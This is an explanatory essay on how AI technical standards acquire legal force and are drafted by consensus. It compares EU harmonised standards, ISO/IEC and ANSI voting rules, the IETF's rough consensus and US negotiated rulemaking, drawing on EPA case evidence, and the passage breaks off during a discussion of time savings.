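# Writing AI technical standards by consensus, with required expert input

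## Who writes technical standards and how they acquire legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards bodies, most of them private organisations, run the committees that write and approve these documents. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standard-setting in the European Union, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The specification may cover a product's characteristics, such as safety or dimensions, or the terminology and test methods that go with the product.

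Standards are starting to carry legal weight in AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, but it leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. Committees of standards bodies can draft this detail by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Regulators sometimes convene negotiating groups of the interests that a rule will affect, and public authorities sometimes appoint experts to write a text after consulting interested parties. Each arrangement has to bring scientific knowledge into the text and needs a way to proceed when participants dispute that knowledge.

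Virtually all credit cards are numbered under a standard called ISO/IEC 7812, according to *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) by ISO/IEC JTC 1, the main international committee for information technology. The first digits of the card number identify the institution that issued the card. The committee's experts wrote the standard with the American Bankers Association and card companies, and later lengthened the issuer's identifier from six digits to eight so that banks would not run out of numbers.

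### Why laws leave the detail to standards

A law can require that a toy be safe and leave the specific tests to a standard. This example, from Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report on EU standards, describes fairly well how EU product law works in general. Under an approach called the New Legislative Framework, the statute contains only "essential requirements", and industry experts draft voluntary standards that spell them out. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the AI Act follows this pattern, with deliberately abstract requirements for high-risk systems that companies would struggle to apply as written.

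The practical case for the arrangement is that standards make evidence comparable. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the AI Act specifies outcomes and processes rather than particular designs. Without standards, every provider would have to devise its own proof that its system is good enough, and every assessor would have to judge evidence that differs from one company to the next. A duty to make a system "robust" can be checked only once someone has written down the tests, the kinds of fault to look for and the criteria for passing.

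Another common defence of standards, that they are quicker to update than statutes, is weaker than it sounds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says a European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Gândul notes that legal duties often take effect before companies have the technical documents meant to help them comply.

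No one can cleanly separate technical detail from policy either. How many errors a system may make depends on the consequences of those errors and on what society will tolerate. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same miss rate could be acceptable in content moderation and unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A committee that writes a threshold into a standard is therefore making a choice about risk. The AI Act's drafters evidently expected this, since they allowed the Commission to issue its own text where standards deal insufficiently with fundamental rights.

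### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dominate international standard-setting. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the United Kingdom. The two run a joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which reports having 47 participating national bodies and more than 4,500 experts. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes international AI standards.

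Europe also has its own standards bodies. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) covers most sectors, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) covers electrotechnical products, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) covers telecommunications and information technology. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Individual experts join it by applying through their national standards body.

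Procedures differ between organisations, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages in all of them. ISO describes the following sequence.

1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes a new standard, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether the world needs it. Enough of them must also promise experts to do the work.
2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text. National bodies nominate many of these people, but in the group they act as independent experts and do not represent their countries. They produce successive drafts until they agree that they have found the best technical solution.
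3. **Committee draft.** The parent committee circulates the text to its national members for comment. The committee may go through several drafts before it reaches consensus on the technical content.
4. **Enquiry.** Every ISO member body receives the draft, shows it to interested parties at home, and bases its vote on their comments. ISO allows 12 weeks for this ballot in its *Stage codes*.
5. **Approval.** The member bodies cast a final yes-or-no vote. If the text fails, it goes back to the committee together with the technical reasons that the opponents gave.
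6. **Publication.** ISO's central secretariat issues the standard.

In the second stage, specialists argue with one another as individuals. From the third stage onwards, countries comment and vote through their national bodies, so a scientist who lost an argument in the working group can reopen it only by persuading one of those bodies to take it up.

Bisconti and Galisai describe the controlled vocabulary that European drafters use, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A group that cannot agree on a requirement can often agree on the same sentence with "should" in place of "shall", but the standard then requires less.

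European drafts also go through a public enquiry and a formal vote of the national standards bodies. Where possible, the European committees work in parallel with ISO under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, which lets them adopt an international text instead of writing their own. While a harmonised standard, the type that supports an EU law, is being prepared, national bodies may not publish a new national standard that would prejudice the result. Once it is adopted, each body must withdraw its conflicting standards within a reasonable deadline.

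In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, coordinates a more decentralised system. ANSI accredits the professional societies, trade associations and other groups that write standards, but does not write them itself. It approves many of their documents as American National Standards, represents the country in ISO, and provides the secretariat of JTC 1. The United States has no general counterpart to the European procedure for turning a standard into evidence of legal compliance. An American standard usually becomes binding when a legislature or agency refers to it in a rule, or when a buyer writes it into a contract.

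Technical standards also come from outside the formal standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1 acknowledges that many new information technology standards begin in industry consortia, partly because companies consider them faster and because most consortia give their documents away.

### The European route to legal effect

The European route begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to draft a standard, sets a deadline and determines what the document must cover. Before making the request, the Commission must consult those organisations, EU-funded stakeholder groups and sectoral experts. An organisation that receives a request has one month to say whether it accepts. Under the EU's regulation, the resulting standard must be "market-driven", take account of the public interest and the policy objectives in the request,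 and rest on consensus. Those aims can conflict, and the regulation does not rank them.

Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the finished standard. Companies can still supply the experts who draft the text, but they have no vote of their own on its adoption.

For the AI Act, the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers to spot quality problems early and keep the work in line with the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ on the standards, these officials do not take part in the drafting.

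Each harmonised standard has an annex, Annex Z, that maps its clauses to the legal provisions they support. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. After the national bodies adopt the standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.

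A standard acquires legal force through that citation. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. If a company follows a cited standard on logging, for example, a regulator who doubts its logs has to show that they fall short of the Act. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, limits the presumption to the requirements the standard covers, so the company gains nothing on human oversight or data quality if the standard does not deal with them.

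Publication alone does not give a standard legal force, even an international one. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and it has attracted wide attention from companies and governments. The Commission nevertheless found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested a separate European standard. Only about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards support EU law in this way, according to Gândul.

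A company can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance by other means. A large developer with its own test laboratory and lawyers can realistically do this, but a small one may not be able to afford to develop and defend its own method. For the small developer, a formally voluntary standard can work much like a rule.

Governments keep some control over a harmonised standard after the standards committee has finished it. A member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then consults a committee or sectoral experts and decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If the reference is withdrawn, the standard still exists, but following it no longer gives a presumption of conformity with the law.

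### When the Commission writes the text itself

The AI Act allows the European Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical requirements of its own, as a fallback when standards are not available or not adequate. The Commission's *Article 41*, its online copy of the provision, lists the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and at least one of these must then be true: no organisation accepted the request, the standards missed the deadline, they did not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or they did not comply with the request. The *Official Journal* must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable period.

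The Commission must consult an advisory forum while it drafts the specifications, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on them. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

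Experts disagree about whether this fallback supports the committees or undercuts them. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, identifies a copyright problem, since standards bodies own their texts. If the Commission copies international standards into its specifications without payment, it invites lawsuits and harms cooperation. Leaving them out may cause European rules to drift away from global practice.

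The Commission still wants to use common specifications more widely. According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, it proposed in May 2025 to build them systematically into EU product law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission went further on 6 October 2026 and proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The proposal would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and would let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission expects the whole package to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have yet to consider it.

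### Four ways of drafting compared

Two other procedures fall between standard-setting by a committee and rulemaking by a regulator. In US negotiated rulemaking, an agency negotiates the text of a proposed rule with representatives of affected interests. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties.

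| | Who holds the pen | Who must agree | Where experts enter | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee standard** (EU harmonised standard) | Working groups of a standards body | National standards bodies; then the Commission, before citation | As drafters in the working groups | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation |
| **Negotiated rule** (US) | A committee of affected interests that includes the agency | The committee's members; the agency keeps the final decision | As committee members or as advisers | Binding once the agency has taken public comment and issued a final rule |
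| **Expert-drafted code** (EU code for general-purpose AI) | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appoints | No vote of those consulted; public authorities assess the code and each provider decides whether to sign | As authors, and among those who comment | Voluntary; a way to show compliance, without presumption of conformity |
| **Regulator's text** (EU common specifications) | The Commission | A committee of member-state representatives | Through the advisory forum | Presumption of conformity; others must justify an equivalent solution |

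A document's legal effect does not depend on how much expertise went into drafting it. Specifications written by Commission officials can carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard that specialists spent years developing, while a code written by independent experts carries none. The European Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". That is accurate when comparing standards with codes of practice, but common specifications under Article 41 can also carry the presumption.

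The AI Act would also allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models, with the same presumption. The standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, so the code of practice is the main detailed text for developers of the most capable models. Which of those developers face the strictest duties depends largely on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a rough indicator of capability and attach extra duties above a threshold, which the AI Act sets at 10^25 FLOP.

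## What counts as consensus

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean that a committee has dealt with opposition well enough to go ahead, even if not everyone agrees. Each body sets its own test for this, so the same vote can approve a standard under one body's rules and reject it under another's.

### Four definitions

The international standards bodies take their definition from Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), a vocabulary of standardisation last confirmed in August 2024. It defines consensus as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group among those affected. The committee must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

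Under the current edition of the Directives, the procedural rules of ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership decides which interests are important and when opposition counts as sustained (ISO/IEC, 2026). Opposition is "sustained" only if participants voice it at minuted meetings and an important part of the interests concerned keeps it up. The leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the objection and carry on. According to ISO (2026), this edition came into force on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1, so the international AI committee now follows the same text as every other committee.

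The American definition of consensus is based on agreement, whereas Guide 2's is based on the absence of opposition. In its Essential Requirements, the rules for developing American National Standards, ANSI (2025) defines consensus as "substantial agreement" among "directly and materially interested parties". That means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. Developers must also consider all objections and try to resolve them. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these requirements remain in effect unchanged.

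US negotiated rulemaking has the strictest default definition of consensus. The statute, published on GovInfo, defines it as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented" on the negotiating committee. Before debating the rule, the committee may agree to use a weaker test, either general concurrence or another definition that it specifies.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer organisation that writes many of the internet's core protocols, works by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), an explanatory memo published as RFC 7282, says the IETF is not supposed to run by majority rule. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, which shows the direction and strength of feeling without producing a tally. A group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if some objectors did not get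 what they wanted. The chair decides whether the group has reached it. Under the IETF's formal rules for working groups, 51 per cent is not enough, a point that the guide *How the IETF works* also covers.

### Believing, accepting and staying silent

A committee can reach consensus without its members believing the same thing, although people often assume they do. Suppose a draft AI standard requires developers to run a particular robustness test. One engineer votes for it because she believes the test catches most dangerous faults. A company's representative doubts this, but accepts the clause because the test is cheap and the other proposals are worse. A small national body abstains because it has nobody who understands the test. Nobody has opposed the draft, so the committee can publish it, although only one of the three thinks the test works.

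Guide 2 defines consensus by the absence of opposition, so silence can satisfy it. ANSI's "agreement" and the US statute's "concurrence" come closer to acceptance, since a party can concur in a rule while doubting the facts behind it. The IETF's procedure comes closest to determining who is right, because the chair has to consider the substance of objections. Even there, a group can go ahead with a design that some participants still consider mistaken.

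None of the four definitions requires anyone to state that they believe the evidence for a text. The procedure establishes only that enough of the people who had a say found the text tolerable, so a consensus standard doesn't prove that experts think a test works. Knowing that a text was tolerable is useful for a plug or a file format, where much of the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. It is less reassuring for a safety test, which can fail to detect a hazard no matter how many companies have adopted it.

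ISO/IEC encourages national bodies to abstain from a ballot when they lack a national consensus or expert input. The advice is sensible, since an uninformed vote adds nothing. But abstentions are not counted, so a highly technical draft may pass on the votes of a small group of countries.

### One vote under different rules

In a hypothetical committee, thirty national bodies vote on a draft, with 19 in favour, 8 against and 3 abstaining. All thirty are "participating members", meaning they have committed to active work on the committee.

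ISO and IEC apply the same two tests to an International Standard at the enquiry and final approval stages. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, International Standard | 19 of 27 for (70.4%); 8 of 27 against (29.6%) | Fails, with more than a quarter against |
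| The same, if two negative votes lack technical comments | 19 of 25 for (76%); 6 of 25 against (24%) | Passes |
| ISO/IEC, Technical Specification | 19 of 27 for (70.4%) | Passes, since it needs only two-thirds |
| ANSI's example of a voting rule | 30 of 30 took part; 19 of 27 for (70.4%) | Passes |
| US negotiated rulemaking, default test | 8 dissenting interests | Fails; a single one would be enough |
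| IETF rough consensus | No decisive count | Depends on whether the group has addressed the objections |
| CEN and CENELEC weighted vote | Depends on each member's weight | Depends on which members voted against |

In this example the two-thirds test has no effect, because the limit of one-quarter negative votes already requires at least 75 per cent in favour. The test matters when national bodies outside the committee also vote, because it stops them from pushing through a text that more than a third of the participating members oppose. If the participating members vote 11 to 6 in favour and thirteen other national bodies all vote yes, only 6 of the 30 votes are negative, but the draft still fails because 11 of 17 is just under two-thirds.

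The rule on technical comments changes the outcome even when no country changes its position. Its purpose is reasonable, since a committee cannot fix a problem that nobody has described, and the committee's officers cannot simply discard comments they dislike. If it is unclear whether a comment is technical, the committee manager must contact the national body within two weeks, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to the organisation's technical management board. A country that opposes an AI standard for tolerating too much discrimination would be wise to phrase its complaint as a defect in a metric or a test.

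Supporters could get the same result by persuading two of the eight opponents to abstain. The draft would pass by 19 votes to 6, and the two countries that abstained would not have had to endorse any of it.

A committee whose draft misses the thresholds can revise it, abandon it or turn it into a Technical Specification, a lesser type of document meant partly for subjects still under development. It may contain requirements, and it needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, with no separate limit on negative votes. If nobody switched sides, the eight members who blocked the International Standard could not block much the same text as a Technical Specification.

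ANSI gives an example voting rule but lets developers propose another method. In the example, a majority of the voting group must take part, with abstentions counted as taking part, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. Under this rule, the American committee approves its standard with the same votes that defeated the international one.

In a negotiated rulemaking, the three abstentions would also be a problem if they came from represented interests, because an interest that abstains has not clearly concurred. A committee would benefit from deciding in advance how it will treat abstentions.

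Under rough consensus, the chair can learn rather little from the tally. Resnick says in two section headings that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five for and a hundred against might still be. The chair can go ahead if all eight opponents repeat an objection that the group has already examined and answered, but should not if one of them has found a flaw that nobody has dealt with, even with 19 people in favour.

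In the European case, too, the result depends on which members object, not just how many. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, adoption of a European standard depends on the vote of a subset of members called "Blue-type". If they reject a draft that the whole membership approves, the result is "pending". The technical committee then discusses the draft and sends its advice to CEN's technical board. If the board's delegates cannot reach consensus, its Blue-type members make the final decision by weighted vote. Weighting can let a minority of countries outvote a majority. With hypothetical weights of ten votes for each of the eight opponents and three for each of the nineteen supporters, the supporters would hold only 57 of 137 votes, or 42 per cent. European committees can sometimes skip the later formal vote, an option that became important for the AI standards in 2025.

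### A correct objection that nobody else shares

Voting rules deal with organised opposition, but they help less when one specialist is right and everyone else is wrong. For example, a statistician in a working group might show that an AI system can pass the draft's accuracy test by memorising the test questions, while her colleagues consider the risk negligible.

At ISO or IEC, the leadership would first ask whether an important part of the interests concerned shares her opposition. One person will rarely count as such a part, so the leaders can note her view and continue. When the national bodies later comment on the draft, hers can raise the point if it agrees to. Committees must respond to every comment, and after the enquiry the secretariat must prepare a report with an observation on each one, but the response may be a refusal. If her national body alone then votes against the draft,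 it casts one vote among perhaps 27. The chair has to take a disputed draft to a meeting only when at least two participating members disagree with the proposed way forward, so her national body would also need an ally to force a discussion.

The effect of an objection also depends on when it is raised. At the final approval stage, a committee can no longer make technical changes, so it files the comments for the standard's next review. Someone whose objection would have led to a rewrite a year earlier must now either get the whole document rejected or wait for that review.

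A national body can appeal within eight weeks of a decision, first to the parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the organisation's council. It can argue that the committee broke the rules or that the decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. But an appeal over a draft is admissible only if it raises a question of principle or if the draft's content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. An appeal over a flawed accuracy test might qualify on safety grounds, but the national body would have to present the flaw as more than a technical disagreement. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the approval stage.

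ANSI's rules give the statistician more rights as an individual. She can comment during the public review without belonging to the committee. The developer must try to resolve her objection, tell her in writing what it decided and why, and inform her of the right to appeal if she remains unsatisfied. ANSI treats an objection as resolved only when a commenter accepts the proposed solution or a negative voter agrees to change the vote, so the committee cannot declare her objection resolved without her agreement. It must send an unresolved objection to all its voting members, who may then change their votes, and in most cases it must also report the objection to ANSI's Board of Standards Review.

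The members may read her argument and still approve the draft. She can then appeal if the decision affects her directly and adversely. An academic with no product on the market may find that hard to show. Standards developers must hear procedural appeals, including a complaint that a technical issue did not get due process. They may choose whether to hear an appeal claiming that the committee got the statistics wrong.

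These protections are weaker when ANSI developers issue a provisional standard, an expedited document that lasts at most two years. Approval still requires two-thirds of those voting, and the members must see any comments submitted with the ballot, but the developer need not try to resolve those comments or offer an appeal beforehand. Anyone harmed by the document can later ask for its withdrawal.

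In a negotiated rulemaking under the default test, a specialist can block consensus by withholding concurrence only if she speaks for one of the represented interests. If she is just an adviser, the members can agree without her. The veto protects sound objections, but a representative who is mistaken or holding out for a concession can use it just as effectively.

Rough consensus is the only one of these rules under which being right is supposed to matter regardless of how many people agree. A chair who follows Resnick's approach has to determine whether the group has an answer to the memorisation problem, and support for the draft does not count as one. The chair may proceed despite a continuing objection once the group has properly considered it. The IETF's general procedures also let a participant appeal on the ground that a working group made an incorrect technical choice, which goes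 further than the appeal that ANSI guarantees.

The weakness is that a person still has to judge whether the answer to an objection is good enough. If nobody else shares the objection because nobody else understands it, the chair may not understand it either. A duty to respond helps bring a neglected argument into the open, but it doesn't give people the expertise to assess it. When the underlying science is in dispute, a vote decides what the document will contain but doesn't resolve the dispute.

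### Does consensus make a standard better?

A manufacturer, a customer and a testing laboratory have reasons to look for different faults in the same draft. If all of them have looked, put their objections in writing and received replies, the surviving text has arguably been tested more thoroughly than its author could have tested it alone. This argument depends more on the duties to answer comments than on the final count.

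Probability theory also offers some support for counting votes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 27 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 86 per cent of the time. Standards committees do not fit these assumptions well. Delegates vote on whether to accept a document, which is a different question from whether its claims are true. They also read the same draft, hear the same arguments and sometimes work for branches of the same company, so the 27 votes may reflect only a few independent judgements about the evidence.

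ISO/IEC itself makes the narrower claim that consensus is necessary for a standard to be widely accepted and used. This is plausible, because companies are more likely to adopt a text they had a chance to change. But adoption is evidence of quality only to the extent that adopters can tell a good standard from a bad one, and many can't do that for a new kind of AI test.

One objection to consensus is that drafters can reach agreement by making the text worse. Resnick reports that people increasingly leave IETF groups believing that consensus has produced horrible compromises to satisfy "everyone's pet peeve". He regards such outcomes as signs that a group is not really practising rough consensus. That defence is partly fair, but a method is hard to test if every bad result counts as a failure to use it.

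A subtler problem is that vague wording can hide disagreement. Suppose eight members oppose a clause that requires a named robustness test and a maximum failure rate. The drafters replace it with a requirement to test robustness "using appropriate methods", and the next ballot passes 27 to 0, although nobody has learned anything new about robustness. Members who wanted a strict test can read the new clause as requiring one, while those who opposed it can read it as requiring almost nothing. They still disagree about what developers should do, and the dispute will return when an assessor has to decide whether a product complies.

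The new limits on project time may add to the temptation. Under the rules that took effect in October 2026, ISO automatically cancels a project that does not reach approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for International Standards. A deadline can stop a minority from arguing indefinitely, but it also gives supporters of a precise draft a reason to accept a weaker one as the deadline approaches.

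ANSI requires developers to open every substantive change to public comment. It classes a change from "shall" to "should" as substantive, along with any addition, deletion or revision of a requirement. A committee therefore cannot quietly turn an obligation into advice after the public has reviewed the draft. This safeguard works less well against a clause that was vague from the start, because there is no change to notice.

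Having two competent assessors apply the text separately to the same system, then comparing their verdicts, would be a better check than the size of the majority. If the verdicts differ, the committee has probably left its disagreement for the assessors to settle. Comparing successive drafts can also help show why opposition fell. A drop in opposition is some evidence of improvement if it followed the correction of a test, but not if the drafters had deleted the test.

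Instead of settling for vague wording, an ISO/IEC committee that cannot resolve the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification while it works towards a full standard. Competing specifications may offer different technical solutions, as long as they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. An AI developer would learn more from two precise but incompatible tests, each open to use and criticism, than from one sentence about appropriate methods that every country had approved.

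## Negotiated rulemaking and its record

US federal agencies usually draft a regulation themselves, publish the draft for comment and then issue a final text. Negotiated rulemaking adds a round of talks with the affected interests before the agency publishes its draft. Philip Harter, an administrative law scholar, argued for this in a 1982 article, and Congress gave the procedure a legal framework in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Researchers have since timed these negotiations, counted the lawsuits that followed and interviewed participants, but they still disagree about what the results mean.

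Harter thought ordinary rulemaking worked too much like a lawsuit. According to *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Kerwin and Langbein, 1995), he argued that parties who expect a fight take extreme positions and pay for research mainly to rebut each other. In a negotiation they could rank their concerns, concede the minor ones and look at the evidence together.

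### From first soundings to a draft rule

The head of the agency first decides whether the subject suits negotiation. *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021) lists the factors in the Act. The rule should significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and a balanced committee should have a reasonable chance of agreeing within a fixed time. The agency must also consider whether negotiating would delay the rule unreasonably and whether it can commit to proposing what the committee agrees on.

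Harter's own criteria were stricter. He thought negotiation would fail if one party could get its way without the others, or if the dispute involved deeply held values. He also excluded questions that better research could answer. This exclusion matters for technical rules. If people disagree about whether a test detects a fault, they should probably try it on some faulty products before bargaining over it.

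In practice, agencies have been less systematic about choosing which rules to negotiate. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found no sign that the agency had applied strict criteria. EPA staff gave 14 different reasons for choosing those rules.

An agency may then appoint a convener, an impartial person who talks to those likely to be affected. The convener reports on whether a committee is feasible and who might sit on it. If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with the proposed scope, agenda and schedule. The public has at least 30 days to comment, apply for a seat or nominate someone else.

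The Negotiated Rulemaking Act limits a committee to 25 members unless the agency needs more. EPA's committees had between 17 and 31. Members are chosen to represent interests, so an agency can turn down an applicant if it thinks another member already represents the same interest. In Kerwin and Langbein's study, about 12 per cent of respondents had to press EPA for a seat, and 35 per cent thought some interest was missing, most often environmental groups, small businesses or unions.

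A facilitator usually chairs the meetings and must do so impartially. Three-quarters of participants in the EPA negotiations saw no bias in their facilitator. Those who did mostly complained that the facilitator favoured EPA, and some thought this was because the agency was paying. One participant said a facilitator had presented a compromise as his own idea when EPA had written it.

The agency has a seat too, so it negotiates with the other members and later decides what to do with the result. *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urges agencies to send someone senior enough to speak for them. It also urges them to say at the outset which options they have ruled out. Otherwise the members may spend months on a text that the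 agency was never going to accept.

The committee adopts its own ground rules, which can change the default requirement of unanimity. In 1995, a committee on hospice payments settled for a package that all its members "could live with". Another committee, on accessible aircraft lavatories, allowed up to two negative votes on each issue. Ground rules can be contentious, and some participants in EPA negotiations complained of losing two full working sessions to them.

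If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If it does not, it may report the points it did agree on, and individual members may send in their own material. Either way, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and consider them before issuing a final rule.

### What the agency can do with an agreed text

An agreed text does not bind the agency, which may propose all of it, part of it or something else. Carey thinks an agency is unlikely to depart from a consensus, because doing so would invite criticism from the members and possibly litigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that the agreement does not bind the other parties either.

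The agency's staff may still have a lot to write after the committee agrees. In at least one case, EPA staff had to turn a skeletal statement of principles into a regulation several hundred pages long. Even so, 77 per cent of Kerwin and Langbein's respondents saw only minor differences, or none, between what their committee agreed and what EPA proposed.

Public comments then changed some of the rules, sometimes substantially. EPA's rule on cleaner-burning fuels attracted 322 letters, comments and other items after the proposal, and 83 per cent of the respondents from that negotiation reported major differences between the proposed and final versions. The rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, had the joint support of two industry groups, a national environmental group, a union and an association of air pollution officials. Yet in a random sample of ten comments on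 it, nine came from environmental groups or private citizens, and all nine opposed the rule. Including a national environmental group on a committee therefore does not guarantee the support of the people that group might seem to represent.

The EPA committees formally ceased to function once the agency published a proposal, because it could not fund participants after that point. Members could still lobby as individuals. About 80 per cent of respondents from big business reported moderate or major effort at this stage, while 70 per cent of environmental respondents reported little or none. A small group that had won a concession in the committee might have had no one available to defend it a year later.

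Courts review a negotiated rule the same way they review any other. Freeman and Langbein note in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000) that Congress specifically declined to set a more lenient standard of review. Anyone with standing can sue, and the agency must then defend the rule. If a challenger claims that the agency's evidence is weak, the agency cannot answer that everyone on the committee accepted it.

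### Who brings the evidence

The Act requires an agency to consider whether it can give the committee adequate resources, including technical assistance, but does not specify how scientific evidence should reach the members. In the EPA negotiations, members got most of their information from their own organisations (29 per cent of answers), EPA (20 per cent), other participants (17 per cent) and coalition allies (14 per cent).

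These averages combine groups that differed widely. Big businesses drew on their own resources in 46 per cent of their answers, and environmental groups in only 13 per cent. The environmental groups relied mostly on EPA and the other parties, so they often judged a proposal using data from the people who had made it. No environmental representative reported having all the information needed. They were also the most sceptical about the reliability of the information they had, which seems reasonable given where it came from.

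When Kerwin and Langbein asked why necessary information had not been available, the most common answer, at 31 per cent, was that somebody knew it and did not share it. The cost of obtaining it accounted for another 23 per cent of answers. Harter had hoped that negotiation would end the defensive use of information, but it evidently did not do so completely.

Money for independent advice could narrow the gap, but only a few participants obtained agency funds for research and consultants. Of the ten respondents who reported financial help from EPA, seven were EPA officials, two worked for state or local government and one represented an environmental group.

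Much of the technical work took place in subgroups. According to 59 per cent of answers, a subgroup worked on an issue before the full committee decided it. Some subgroups included people from opposing sides who shared an interest in an issue, so they could question one another's data. Others were caucuses of allies, as in the coke oven negotiation, where participants said the caucuses made all the real decisions and left the full committee to ratify them. Large organisations could send "waves" of specialists to subgroup meetings, while a group with one delegate had to choose which to attend.

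Participants reported that the committees had settled nearly 80 per cent of the disputed issues either by negotiating or by presenting objective data and analysis. Unfortunately, the study does not separate the two. An outsider learns something about the facts when a good measurement settles a dispute, but not when each side gives something up to end it.

### Negotiating the test and the limit together

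An efficiency rule for an appliance needs a limit and a method for testing whether a product meets it. The U.S. Department of Energy's notice *Appliance Standards and Rulemaking Federal Advisory Committee* announced a working group to negotiate both for one type of air conditioner and heat pump. The group would sit under a standing advisory committee, so the department would not have to charter a new committee for each rule.

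It makes sense to negotiate the test and the minimum score together, because how strict a score is depends on the test. Suppose a heat pump scores 12 on an efficiency test at full power and 10 on a test at the lower settings that people use most of the time. A minimum score of 11 would allow the product under the first test and ban it under the second.

Joint negotiation also makes it easier to strike a bad bargain. A manufacturer could appear to concede by accepting a minimum of 11 in exchange for the full-power test, which makes the concession worthless. Completing the test method first would make this harder. The department's proposed rule of February 2019, published on GovInfo, has a section on finalising test procedures before proposing efficiency standards.

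The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional energy planning body that follows these rules closely, told the department that its negotiated rulemaking had been "very successful". The testimony is useful, but it isn't a comparison with rules that the department wrote alone.

EPA's negotiation over wood-burning stoves, which began in 1986, dealt with similar issues and left a fuller record. The committee negotiated emission limits and the tests for certifying that stoves met them. After public comment, EPA changed the role of manufacturers in certification testing and the provisions on accrediting laboratories. One commenter argued that the committee had been biased towards stoves with catalytic converters. If so, the committee's unanimity would have concealed the bias, because the people who preferred another technology were not there to object.

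### Does negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

Early evidence suggested that negotiated rulemaking saved time and money. According to Freeman and Langbein, an EPA-commissioned study found that the agency's first seven negotiations produced rules faster than the ordinary procedure. EPA calculated that it spent about half the usual time and money collecting and analysing data and responding to comments.

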